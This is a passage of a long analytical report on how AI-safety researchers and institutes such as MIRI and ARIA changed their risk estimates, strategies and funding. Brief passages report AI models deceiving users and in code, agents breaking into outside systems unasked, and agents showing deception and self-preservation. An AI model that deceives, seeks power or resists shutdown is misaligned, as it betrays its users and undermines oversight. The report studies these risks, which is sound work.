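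Losing hope for a coordinated slowdown changed Dalrymple's plan more than his p(doom). He had spoken up for international governance at the 2023 Bletchley summit. By January 2026 he saw little hope in it, partly because governments had lost interest and freely available models kept improving. He even thought a pause would be especially dangerous then, since attackers could soon do serious harm with those models and defenders needed something better.

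He still thinks a better-coordinated humanity should pause for about 12 years, which he estimates would cut the risk to around 2%. He and MIRI therefore disagree more about whether a long halt is achievable than about whether it would help. He also thinks governments won't slow down, partly because alignment is going well, so each government now has more to fear from a rival's AI than from its own.

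His new bet is that well-meaning AI agents will form a coalition, use formal proofs to establish trust with one another, and defend people against the rogue systems he considers inevitable. The coalition would need between 5 and 31 centres of power, enough that no single failure could corrupt it but few enough to reach agreement. He admits that how it would get started is "a bit of a gap in my strategy".

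### What the 5% leaves out

Dalrymple divides his p(doom) into five risks of about 1% each:

- He is wrong that AI tends toward wisdom.
- Solar farms and other machinery take the land that people need for food.
- Someone uses AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon.
- A country attacks with a military AI, wrongly believing that it has a decisive advantage.
- Two powerful but violent coalitions go to war.

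The first figure is remarkably low for a disputed position in moral philosophy. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that Dalrymple is wrong about the attractor, and expects catastrophe in half of those cases, would put that risk alone at 15%, three times his total.

The total also leaves out some outcomes that others would call doom. Dalrymple is certain that biological humans will gradually lose their power over the next century, which he thinks need not be bad. Separately, he sees a 20–30% chance that power becomes concentrated in a somewhat dystopian way. Much of the gap between his number and a typical pessimist's could come from what each counts as doom.

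He doesn't ask anyone to adopt the number. His main evidence is his experience talking to the models, which he says he can't transfer to other people. He told listeners it would be wrong to change their minds because he sounds convinced, and suggests they spend about $50 on their own conversations. His change of mind is still some evidence, because he had built his career on the opposite assumption.

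### Alfour's dissent

Gabriel Alfour, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture with Connor Leahy and others, thinks such conversations are the problem. He and Dalrymple argued about it in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, which they published unedited in January 2026. A natural abstraction is a concept that many different minds would form independently because it captures something real about the world. Dalrymple thought recent models had grasped a natural abstraction of goodness, while Alfour thought neither models nor people had found one.

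Alfour first argues that a real understanding of goodness should help people write better constitutions, resolve the dispute over abortion and decide what someone with absolute power ought to do. He sees no sign that language models help with any of this. Dalrymple offered his own answers. For example, he thought embryo selection was good if it gave parents new options, nobody coerced them and human genetic diversity increased. Alfour replied that the hard part is getting people to trust whoever chooses the criteria.

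Alfour's second argument is that the models still lie to him, in conversation and when they write code. Dalrymple agrees, and says he encounters subtle deceptions every day. But he blames them on training that rewards passing tests, and believes he can see a more truthful tendency underneath. Alfour expects that a million copies of Claude Opus would keep lying to him.

Alfour's third argument concerns Dalrymple himself. Dalrymple thinks a person needs more than 1,000 hours of experience with language models to judge a new one well, and that the judgment then takes about two hours. Alfour answers that 1,000 hours with anything changes a person's associations, tastes and sense of whose opinion matters. He and others had expected that talking to models would make Dalrymple more confident. He also warns that when someone learns to catch increasingly subtle lies and eventually finds none, the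 most likely reason is that the lies have become too subtle to catch.

Dalrymple agreed that he would have stayed away from the models if protecting his own judgement had been his priority. In both 2024 and 2025, he had stopped using them for a week and talked to people before deciding whether to continue. But a week is short compared with 1,000 hours, and people can't easily tell whether their own break has worked.

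Both men's theories predict that Dalrymple would end up convinced, so his conviction doesn't favor either theory. Alfour proposed gathering better evidence, for example by putting models in many real moral situations and recording how they act, or by asking people both men consider exceptionally moral to judge the results. Other people could check this evidence without spending 1,000 hours with a chatbot.

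### Christiano's warning

Christiano has worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government's AI testing centre, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies about 6% in each of the second and third years. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die.

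His first reason is that AI may soon automate AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Better AI would then produce more and better AI researchers. He thinks they could make more progress in algorithms within six months than people have made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

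Christiano's second reason is that companies train AI agents to maximize reward. Researchers have long suspected that this might teach agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. Readers of his statement disagreed about how optimistic he had been. One remembered him and Yudkowsky as the field's two leading voices, with Christiano arguing that alignment was relatively easy. But the same reader quoted a 2016 post in which Christiano was "extremely unhappy" about a significant risk of trouble. In a 2023 post on his views about doom, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

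That 22% estimate is compatible with the new one, which covers only three years. The clearest change is therefore in how soon Christiano expects the danger. He may also think the danger is greater overall, but the two figures don't show that. Readers understood that he had softened the statement because he was becoming a director, so his private view may be bleaker.

Christiano and Dalrymple give different numbers, but both think that training an AI purely for reward can make it deceptive. Dalrymple expects customers and competition to correct this, while Christiano doesn't think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Dalrymple also gave his interview before September, whereas Christiano wrote after a summer in which several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. Dalrymple had said that a big warning shot, different in kind from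 human misuse, could show that people had been wrong to grow more optimistic. The break-ins were small, but nobody had told the agents to attack those systems, so the incidents count somewhat against his view.

Christiano bet in September that a well-informed director could make OpenAI safer. One reader quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the board's safety committee halt the release of a model. Another objected that most of the extinction risk comes before any release, from training models and using them inside the company. One researcher resigned from Constellation, an AI safety community to which Christiano's ideas had contributed a great deal, and argued that AI companies had captured the safety field and that Christiano would no longer be able to speak honestly about them. Christiano's place on the board did not keep him from calling for a pause by November,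 which was more than any company was offering.

### Four shorter histories

| Person | Earlier bet | Later bet | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Technical alignment at Conjecture | Political limits on AI, alongside technical work | From about 2023 | Research can't save anyone if reckless developers remain free to build dangerous AI |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Alignment theory at MIRI | Genetic engineering to produce more capable people | Studied it from about 2022; started a project in 2025 | Alignment is probably too hard for people now alive |
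| John Wentworth | A theory of agents and the concepts they form | Much the same theory, aimed more at reading trained AI systems | Yearly updates from 2021 | Researchers are still confused about the basic concepts |
| Yoshua Bengio | Guaranteed safe AI | "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but doesn't act | 2025 | AI agents were showing signs of deception and self-preservation |

Leahy helped found Conjecture in 2022. EA Crux Project's *Connor Leahy* describes Conjecture's early focus as interpretability and "prosaic" alignment (aligning AI built with existing methods). Prometheans 100+'s *Connor Leahy* lists him as Conjecture's chief executive and the US director of ControlAI. In a forum discussion, Leahy said a good outcome also requires governance, so he has added a bet on governance while keeping his earlier bet on technical research.

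Leahy was already sceptical that ambitious technical plans could finish in time. Dalrymple remembers Leahy telling him that Dalrymple's 2022 plan would take 30 to 60 years and was hopeless. Leahy's confidence that politics can work rests partly on private information and experience that he says he can't easily set out. Outsiders can't check that basis or Dalrymple's impressions of the models, but a vote or a treaty would eventually test Leahy's view.

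Benson-Tilsen moved further from his old work. He concluded that he wasn't smart enough to solve alignment and that probably nobody was, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026). In a 2025 funding appeal, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he wrote that the only hope was to delay advanced AI at least until people could align it, and that smarter people would be more likely to manage that. He had received no money for the project and was living on his savings.

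Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Benson-Tilsen doesn't insist that a halt must come first. When a supporter suggested that smarter people might mainly help by reorganising society so that nobody builds dangerous AI, he was unsure. He replied that ten geniuses in a basement could in principle solve a technical problem, whereas stopping AI research everywhere means persuading huge numbers of people. He also sees a substantial chance that no slowdown succeeds but advanced AI proves hard to build, in which case augmentation could matter without a treaty. One donor, who gave $7,000, was closer to MIRI's view and called a long stop to AI development the best hope.

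Benson-Tilsen supported his claim that alignment is too hard by linking to Wentworth's December 2024 critique of the field. Wentworth argued that most alignment researchers work on easy problems because they can make visible progress on them. He proposed recruiting people with stronger technical skills, of the kind a physics postdoc might have. Both men thought the field was failing for lack of ability, but they disagreed about whether enough people with the necessary ability already existed.

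Wentworth is the only one of the four who has mostly kept his bet. In December 2021, in the first of his yearly "The Plan" posts, he proposed to clear up the confusion about what agents are and then build an AI that learns human values. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) covers the theory behind it, including how much information about one part of the world is relevant to distant parts. If different minds summarise that information in the same way, researchers may be able to recognise familiar concepts inside an AI. By the end of 2022 he hoped to find a suitable concept in a trained AI and make it the AI's goal.

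Dalrymple took the phrase "natural abstraction" from Wentworth and drew a much more hopeful conclusion from it. Wentworth's theory can explain why an AI would have a concept of goodness, but having the concept doesn't mean the AI would act on it. A reader of the debate with Alfour raised the same worry. Wentworth's plan includes a step for connecting the concept to the AI's goals, whereas Dalrymple expects the right kind of training to make most of that connection.

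Bengio is more a worried researcher than a clear pessimist. In 2024 he co-authored a proposal for guaranteed safe AI, and in 2025 he proposed Scientist AI and founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. Scientist AI would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would have no goals of its own in the world. It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

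Bengio's new plan keeps the world model and the limit on risk from guaranteed safe AI but depends much less on formal proof, so he has changed his method more than his aim. It also has a familiar weakness, because companies earn money from AI that acts and would need a reason to add a cautious guardrail to it.

### What groups of people think

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field of extinction risk, surveyed the people who were going to attend. Fifty-nine of them allowed the organisers to publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

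Respondents interpreted the question in different ways. Some did not count it as disempowerment if AI successors kept human values, and one put the probability of extinction alone below 10%. Dalrymple might have had to give a very high answer, because he expects biological humans to lose their power. The median therefore cannot be compared directly with his 5%.

The organisers also asked which risks deserved more or less of the community's effort, on a scale from −2 to +2.

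| Area | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power | +0.78 |
| Making the long-term future better, beyond mere survival | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI taking over | −0.14 |

Respondents may still have considered misalignment important despite the last result, because the question was about extra effort and some probably answered according to which problems got the least attention. People who expected advanced AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned quite strongly towards spending less.

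When the organisers asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. MIRI had made a similar shift three years earlier, but most respondents thought the danger was much smaller than MIRI does, so people can evidently prefer politics to more technical research without being alignment pessimists.

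The survey's organisers published no breakdown of priorities by level of risk, so readers can't tell how the nine most worried respondents ranked their bets. Expecting advanced AI soon is a poor proxy for a high risk estimate, because the correlation between the two was only 0.25, so timing accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The list of risks and fields also had no separate entry for a halt. One respondent would have added one and marked it "much more", because the alternatives looked so fragile.

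Critics said that most attendees came from one cluster of like-minded organisations, and that some had read widely shared memos about AI-enabled seizures of power before they answered. One critic said a representative survey would need to include MIRI and the campaign for a pause as separate schools of thought. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about these questions long before, and that their answers varied widely. Both points seem fair. The survey also happened only once, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

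In 2023, Yudkowsky tried a different way of collecting opinions by opening a market on the prediction site Manifold. Traders bet on why advanced AI will turn out acceptably, if it does. One answer is that humanity coordinates long enough to develop augmentation or uploading, which is close to his own preferred plan. Another is that ordinary alignment methods prove easier than he predicts.

Prices in such a market are easy to misread because traders bet only on what would explain a good outcome. Suppose someone sees an 8% chance that ordinary alignment works, a 2% chance that a halt and augmentation work, and a 90% chance of disaster. That person should price ordinary alignment at 80%, its share of the 10% chance of a good outcome, but could still think a halt and augmentation are a better use of extra effort. Traders also can't collect if everyone dies. And because anyone can trade, we can't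 separate out the pessimists' views here either.

### Why the same evidence led to opposite conclusions

Two people with the same p(doom) can see the same evidence and still end up far apart if they disagree about what a dangerous AI would look like. Suppose both start at 75%, and both think that if AI is going to turn out well, there is a 90% chance that today's models will give wise answers to moral questions. The first thinks the chance is only 10% if AI is heading for disaster, while the second thinks it is 80%, because a model trained on human writing can imitate wisdom whatever it ends up doing.

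The models then give wise answers. In 1,000 such cases, 250 would turn out well, and 225 of those would include wise answers. Both people do the arithmetic correctly, but the first expects wise answers in 75 of the 750 disasters, so their p(doom) falls to 25%. The second expects them in 600, so theirs falls only to about 73%.

The first person reasons like Dalrymple and the second more like Alfour. Dalrymple has said that what he saw in recent models was "vastly more likely" under his childhood beliefs than under the ones that replaced them. He could judge this quickly because he already had a theory that intelligence brings wisdom. Someone who had never found that theory plausible would have needed far more evidence to accept it.

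Prior beliefs also affect which evidence seems relevant. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira interviews Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher with a p(doom) of 90%. Byrnes expects language models to stop improving before they become truly dangerous, and fears a later kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. On that view, even a perfectly behaved chatbot is little comfort. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make an early plateau look less likely, but they don't show that the later kind would be safe.

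Some pessimists have revised their account of how AI leads to doom without changing their conclusion. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, would once have expected humans to have lost control of the future by the time AI was as general and useful as it is today. In *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario*, he admits that this would have been wrong and sets out a revised scenario. He deserves credit for saying so openly, but years of living safely with such AI should have lowered his p(doom) at least a little.

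In his debate with Dalrymple, Alfour said that people can keep a theory going by adding small exceptions to it, because they rarely meet a single fact that proves them wrong. He meant this as a warning to Dalrymple, who treats the models' lies as a side effect of bad training, but MIRI's critics make much the same complaint about pessimists.

Prior beliefs do not settle everything, since Dalrymple and Christiano both moved away from the positions they were known for. Andrew Critch, the other researcher whose change Dalrymple describes, moved only part of the way. His ideas about ethics resemble Dalrymple's, and in 2022 his p(doom) was also between 70% and 80%. Dalrymple says it is now below 50%, partly because of their conversations, and that Critch mainly worries that people will fail to coordinate. Critch's change is therefore not independent support for Dalrymple's, but it shows that someone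 can accept much of Dalrymple's philosophy and still see several times the risk that he does.

Dalrymple expects much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas to clear up by 2032, a prediction that could help settle his dispute with Alfour. Alfour would be impressed if people reliably solved coordination problems, or if the answers to some long-standing moral questions became common knowledge without chatbots simply persuading everyone. But if Christiano is right about the next three years, the most dangerous decisions about AI will come before anyone can check Dalrymple's prediction.

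## What accounts and staff records show about money and people

Dalrymple, Christiano and the others gave their own reasons for changing their minds, but outsiders can't check how accurately they remembered those reasons. Accounts and staff records contain few reasons, but the many dates in them can show whether money or staff changed before a ranking did.

Comparing dates works best for MIRI, because American charities have to file a public tax return every year.

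### MIRI's income and spending

The figures for 2012 to 2024 come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that collects MIRI's tax returns. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

| Year | MIRI's first choice | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Community building | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
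| 2013 | Agent foundations | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2014 | Agent foundations | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 2015 | Agent foundations | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2016 | Agent foundations | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 2017 | 2017 programme | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 2018 | 2017 programme | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 2019 | 2017 programme | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 2017 programme | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | None settled | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
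| 2022 | None settled | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | International halt | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | International halt | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| 2025 (estimate) | International halt | – | 7.1 | 10.0 |

The 2025 figures are MIRI's own estimates and leave out the fundraiser it held that December. Its published totals agree closely with the returns. In late 2024, MIRI said it had spent $5.4M to $7.7M a year from 2019 to 2023, and the returns show $5.3M to $7.7M. Its forecasts are less accurate. It expected to spend $5.6M in 2024 but spent $6.5M.

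MIRI's turn to mathematics in 2013 cost it some income. Its earnings from services, probably mostly tickets to the Singularity Summit, fell from $295,086 in 2012, which was 18% of its total income, to $1,203 in 2013. MIRI also made $365,806 from selling assets in 2013, which offset the loss that year, but an institute guided mainly by income would have had a good reason to keep its conference.

Most of the money for the 2017 programme also came after MIRI had chosen it. MIRI announced the new direction that spring, having taken in $2.4M the year before. Open Philanthropy's larger grant came in October. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) adds that Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave major support in the 2017 fundraiser, and that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $1.01M that year. MIRI's spending rose by only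 20% in 2017, but by 2020, when its team was largest, it was more than four times the 2016 level. So the gifts help explain how big the programme became, but not why MIRI started it.

### The gifts of 2020 and 2021

When MIRI announced in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed, more than two thirds of its funding that year had come from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given $4.38M, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) $903,000 and everyone else about $1.1M. MIRI probably wasn't trying to please Open Philanthropy, a research funder, by announcing that its main research had failed. Still, a funder that important can influence an institute without asking for anything, because the leaders know they need its money. MIRI also told other donors that it would wait to make its case until its plans were more solid.

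Five months later MIRI became much less dependent on any single funder. The anonymous investor from 2017 gave it cryptocurrency that it sold for $15.6M, its largest donation ever. MIRI could spend up to $2.5M of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6M became available in 2025. Buterin then gave cryptocurrency worth $4.4M. MIRI's 2021 tax return shows contributions of $25.8M. It doesn't list cryptocurrency gifts separately, but these two would account for 77% of the total.

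A large gift came before the turn to policy, as the money explanation predicts. But the gap was nearly two years, and at the time of the gift MIRI had no plan that a donor could have been paying for. MIRI described Buterin's gift as support for its research program, and the only condition it mentioned on the larger gift was about when it could spend the money. Both donors had also given in 2017, when MIRI had a different first choice. MIRI says that donors with cryptocurrency have tended to support it generously in boom years, so these two may have given so much in 2021 mainly because they trusted MIRI and had more money to give.

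Another possibility is that MIRI lost its main research funder and turned to policy to attract others. Its contributions fell to $1.6M in 2022, so Open Philanthropy can't have given it close to $4.38M that year. The accounts don't show whether MIRI was refused another large grant, but a refusal would not have forced it to change course. At the end of 2022 it had enough money for four and a half years of spending at that year's rate, or about two and a half years without the part of the anonymous gift that it couldn't spend yet.

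MIRI used these savings to pay for its campaign. From 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7M and took in $5.3M, so savings covered more than 70% of its costs. In 2024 it received $596,000 in donations, which was 9% of its spending and slightly less than its investment income. Much of the money for the early campaign therefore came from people who had donated to a research institute.

MIRI's savings made the turn to policy much easier. An institute that had to raise its whole budget every year would have had to persuade its donors first, and in late 2024 MIRI still didn't know how many of its 2019 funders would support the new work. It warned that if raising money proved harder than before, it would have to change its plans drastically. Its charitable status also limits how much it can promote particular policies, which wouldn't have been a problem for a research programme. MIRI took on these risks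 when it could have kept funding research. The savings let its leaders act on their beliefs, but would have allowed almost any other choice as well.

Salaries can also influence people. Yudkowsky's recorded pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023, the year MIRI put policy first. The tax returns give no reason for the increase. The raise is weak evidence that he favoured the change to policy for personal gain, because MIRI could have paid him the same amount to do research. In 2021 it paid Edward Kmett, a research employee, about $600,000. According to MIRI, the 2025 book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

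### How donors responded to the new strategy

MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. It planned one for 2024 but called it off because its investments had done well and it still had two years of reserves. A year later it expected to have $10M left and to spend about $8M in 2026. Two years at that rate would cost $16M, so it set out to raise $6M.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4M, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About 350 donors gave $1.8M, and SFF matched the first $1.6M. More than 70% of the donors' money arrived on or after 25 December. MIRI thinks falling cryptocurrency prices may have reduced the total.

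MIRI's fundraiser fell well short of its goal but was still the largest in its history. The 155 returning donors gave 62% of the individual donations, so the turn to policy had not driven away all of MIRI's earlier supporters. Another 195 people gave for the first time. But the individual donations would have covered less than three months of MIRI's planned spending for 2026.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9M, which completed its $6M fundraising goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave $10M. The fundraiser and Moskovitz's gift together would bring MIRI's expected reserves to about $26M, enough for more than three years at its planned rate of spending.

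All this money arrived at least two and a half years after MIRI turned to policy, so it can't have caused that change, but it could affect what MIRI does next. Moskovitz alone provided about 60% of what MIRI raised in the fundraiser and the following weeks. If MIRI keeps ranking a halt first, outsiders will find it harder to rule out money as a reason than they would have in 2023, when MIRI was spending savings from its research years.

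### Money for the other bets

In 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18M phase of its £59M programme on guaranteed safe AI, or 31% of the total, but kept the money in the programme. An ARIA job advertisement describes a £20M call in the same programme for work on AI and formal methods in cybersecurity. A funding cut therefore can't explain why ARIA gave up the original plan. But the order of events is less informative here than at MIRI, because ARIA both chooses the work and pays for it.

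Human intelligence augmentation has received much less funding. In 2026 SFF planned to give $2M to $4M for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", out of $20M to $40M across all its rounds. It planned to give the same amount to climate change and to animal welfare. Jaan Tallinn was the donor for these rounds and for SFF's main round on AI and other long-term concerns.

Benson-Tilsen helps recommend which applicants SFF should fund in this round, so at least in this case a pessimist is helping to direct the money. But SFF presents enhancement as a way for people to keep pace with AI, not as a way to solve alignment.

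Even the top of the range, $4M, is half of what MIRI planned to spend in 2026. But a donor who wants both augmentation and a halt could reasonably fund the campaign for a halt first.

### Who led MIRI through the changes

Yudkowsky has had a leading role at MIRI throughout its history. Soares has been there for most of the changes but did not lead the turn to mathematics in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director in 2014, and the 2015 tax return lists both him and Soares in the job, with about five months' pay for Muehlhauser. Soares then ran the institute when it started the 2017 programme, gave that programme up and began to turn to policy.

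Soares and Yudkowsky dropped their own projects rather than those of previous leaders. They had helped devise the 2017 programme, and MIRI's *Our Team* describes Soares as the main author of most of the agent foundations agenda.

Malo Bourgon's appointment is the best candidate for a change of leadership that affected MIRI's ranking. The dates are close together:

| Date | Leadership | Strategy |
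|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bourgon starts running MIRI on a trial basis | Yudkowsky's interview on Bankless |
| March 2023 | | Yudkowsky's article in TIME |
| June 2023 | Bourgon officially becomes chief executive | |
| October 2023 | MIRI announces the appointment | It says research is no longer its top priority |
| January 2024 | | MIRI publishes its reasons for putting policy first |

In its October announcement, MIRI (2023) described the leadership change as "coinciding" with the change of focus. The trial began before the TIME article appeared, so the reaction to the article can't have been the original reason for the trial. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and the attention it brought to AI could have prompted both changes.

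Bourgon was also unlikely to impose a new strategy. He had worked at MIRI since 2012 and had already handled much of its daily management. He didn't join the board when he became chief executive, while Soares stayed on it and Yudkowsky became its chair. MIRI said it made Yudkowsky chair because his views already strongly influenced its strategy. Bourgon could hardly have moved MIRI into politics against Soares's and Yudkowsky's wishes, and Yudkowsky made the first public appearances himself.

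Soares explained the handover by saying he thought Bourgon was better placed to use the new political possibilities that growing awareness of AI had opened up over "the past year or so". Before that, morale had been low and he had seen few hopeful paths. He wrote this explanation eight months after the trial began, so the successes of the spring and summer may have influenced how he described the original decision. Still, he was giving up the top job and had little obvious reason to exaggerate how well it suited someone else.

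Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon agreed on policy but had different views about which alignment research was promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget for it. All three still accepted that something other than this research should come first, though they had worked together for years and had surely influenced each other.

### Which staff left, and when

In 2020, MIRI announced that it was moving away from the 2017 programme and that, as a result, some employees who had been particularly suited to that work were leaving. Others stayed to try to rescue the programme or moved to different experiments.

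The tax returns fit this account. Each year they list a few of MIRI's best-paid employees, along with its directors and officers. Two of the five employees on the 2020 list are missing from the 2021 list, which includes people who earned less than those two had in 2020. By 2022 only two of the original five remained, and by 2023 none did. A missing name doesn't prove that someone had left for good, since Duncan Sabien appears in 2022 and 2024 but not in 2023. But so many changes suggest considerable turnover.

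These later disappearances are the best evidence in the records that changes in staff explain MIRI's move to policy. If several well-paid researchers left before MIRI settled on policy, fewer people would have been there to argue for research. Evan Hubinger, who was listed until 2022, had published work comparing leading proposals for aligning AI built with existing methods, and might have resisted the change. However, the returns don't give leaving dates or reasons, and some of the others probably left because MIRI had given up the work it had hired them to do.

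MIRI did not shrink much during this change. It paid its staff $4.1M in 2020, $3.5M in 2022 and $4.3M in 2024. It replaced many of the people who left, and recruited some of the replacements specifically for its new priorities. Gretta Duleba, a relationship counsellor and former engineering manager at Google, joined to run communications. By the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Yudkowsky and Soares. This hiring followed the change in stated priorities, which is consistent with MIRI choosing a strategy and then building a team for it.

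### Where the agent foundations researchers went

The agent foundations team lasted more than a year after MIRI turned to policy. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella.

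MIRI began the year with $19.7M, nearly three times what it had spent in 2023. The agent foundations team had helped produce some of MIRI's best-known results, and its members left for reasons other than a loss of interest in the work. Agent foundations therefore clearly dropped in MIRI's revealed ranking, and the leaders' falling hopes explain this better than a shortage of money or willing researchers.

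The decision puzzled one reader, who asked why MIRI wouldn't at least host people working on these problems if it wanted a halt to give researchers time to solve them. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's communications staff, replied that its leaders did not have enough combined hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. He still thought it was good that the field existed, and said MIRI was open to sponsoring other alignment research.

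This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's earlier rule of finding money for any underfunded idea with a scrap of hope. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski, one of the team's researchers, reported that he had been out of work for over a month and had not secured new funding. By then, MIRI's leaders either did not see even a scrap of hope in the work or no longer followed the rule.

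Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed his mind after talking to the team. He concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could set their own agenda and raise their own money.

Demski carried on with much the same research, as people inside and outside MIRI had advised. He set up a page where supporters could pay him directly. He planned to keep studying when an agent that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. He also wanted to publish more, because working in secret had left him feeling burned out. He thought secrecy slowed research by cutting it off from useful criticism, and noted that some people at MIRI disagreed.

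In 2026, Garrabrant, Demski and their former colleague Sam Eisenstat joined Resolution, an organisation that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded to speed up alignment research through automation. Gillen says in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team will continue in the spirit of MIRI's team. The new projects include a theory of concepts, work on trust and better foundations for game theory.

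Resolution has far more money than MIRI ever had. The grant described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is about three times what MIRI spent from 2010 to 2024. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy. The agent foundations team will get only part of the grant, because it covers all of Resolution, which hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

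Funding affects how much agent foundations research people do. Demski had to look for money when MIRI stopped paying, and a well-funded organisation brought the researchers back together. But the money doesn't seem to have changed how they rank the work. Gillen, a member of the team, still considers efforts to delay or stop the race to superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research, and doubts that his own work will help much if superintelligence comes soon. He has no financial reason to play down work he is paid to do, so his view supports MIRI's low ranking of the research. However, he comes from the same intellectual tradition and isn't an independent judge.

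Moskovitz, directly or through the grant-maker he funds, now supports both MIRI's campaign for a halt and the mathematical research MIRI gave up. If pessimists were simply following the largest available grants, many should by now be moving back towards research.

### The dissent MIRI published

Lisa Thiergart joined MIRI in 2023 to manage its research staff and projects. MIRI printed her dissent in a footnote to its 2024 update.

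Thiergart accepted that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but wanted it to hire more people to do experiments. Thiergart also wanted MIRI's research to support regulation more directly, for example by working out how safety standards could use measurements of AI systems. Thiergart thought that scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies needed technical evidence of the danger, and that MIRI might be unusually able to provide it. Philosophical arguments aimed at the general public seemed less useful to Thiergart.

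The dissent gives some support to the view that people's skills and jobs affect their rankings. A research manager will naturally notice what research could contribute. But communications staff who support a public campaign could be influenced by their jobs in the same way, and Thiergart had substantive reasons for dissenting. MIRI later moved partly in the direction Thiergart wanted, since its governance team does technical work on monitoring chips and verifying treaties. The records don't show whether the dissent contributed to this change.

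Publishing the footnote also made MIRI's decision look less unanimous. MIRI's 2024 tax return still lists Thiergart among its best-paid employees, so Thiergart did not leave immediately after disagreeing in public.

### ARIA's change of director

At ARIA, the change of plan came before the change of director.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | ARIA publishes the full call for the £18M award |
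| 28 November 2025 | Dalrymple, still director, explains why ARIA has stopped the competition |
| Early 2026 | ARIA makes cybersecurity the priority for applications |
| February 2026 | Kathleen Fisher becomes ARIA's chief executive |
| By 30 April 2026 | Nora Ammann succeeds Dalrymple, who becomes a technical adviser |
| May 2026 | The programme publishes its new thesis |

Dalrymple's departure as director therefore can't explain the cancellation. The departure also looks fairly routine. He had served almost three years, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) says directors usually serve three, with a possible two-year extension. The records don't show whether he wanted an extension or could have had one.

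Nora Ammann's appointment brought more continuity than a change of director usually would, because she had already worked under her predecessor, Dalrymple. In *New Executive Team & Board*, she announced that she was leaving PIBBSS, a research organisation she had co-founded, to join Dalrymple, who had encouraged her to apply. She then helped run his programme, and she was already there when ARIA decided to stop the competition. She took part in the conversation that led to that decision and may have influenced it.

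Fisher's arrival better explains where the programme went next, since she specialises in cybersecurity, according to Sifted, a news site that covers European startups. ARIA gives her starting date as February 2026, but it had already chosen her when Dalrymple proposed the verified firewall in November. He may have expected the next chief executive to like the idea, or he may have known that her earlier project at DARPA had worked.

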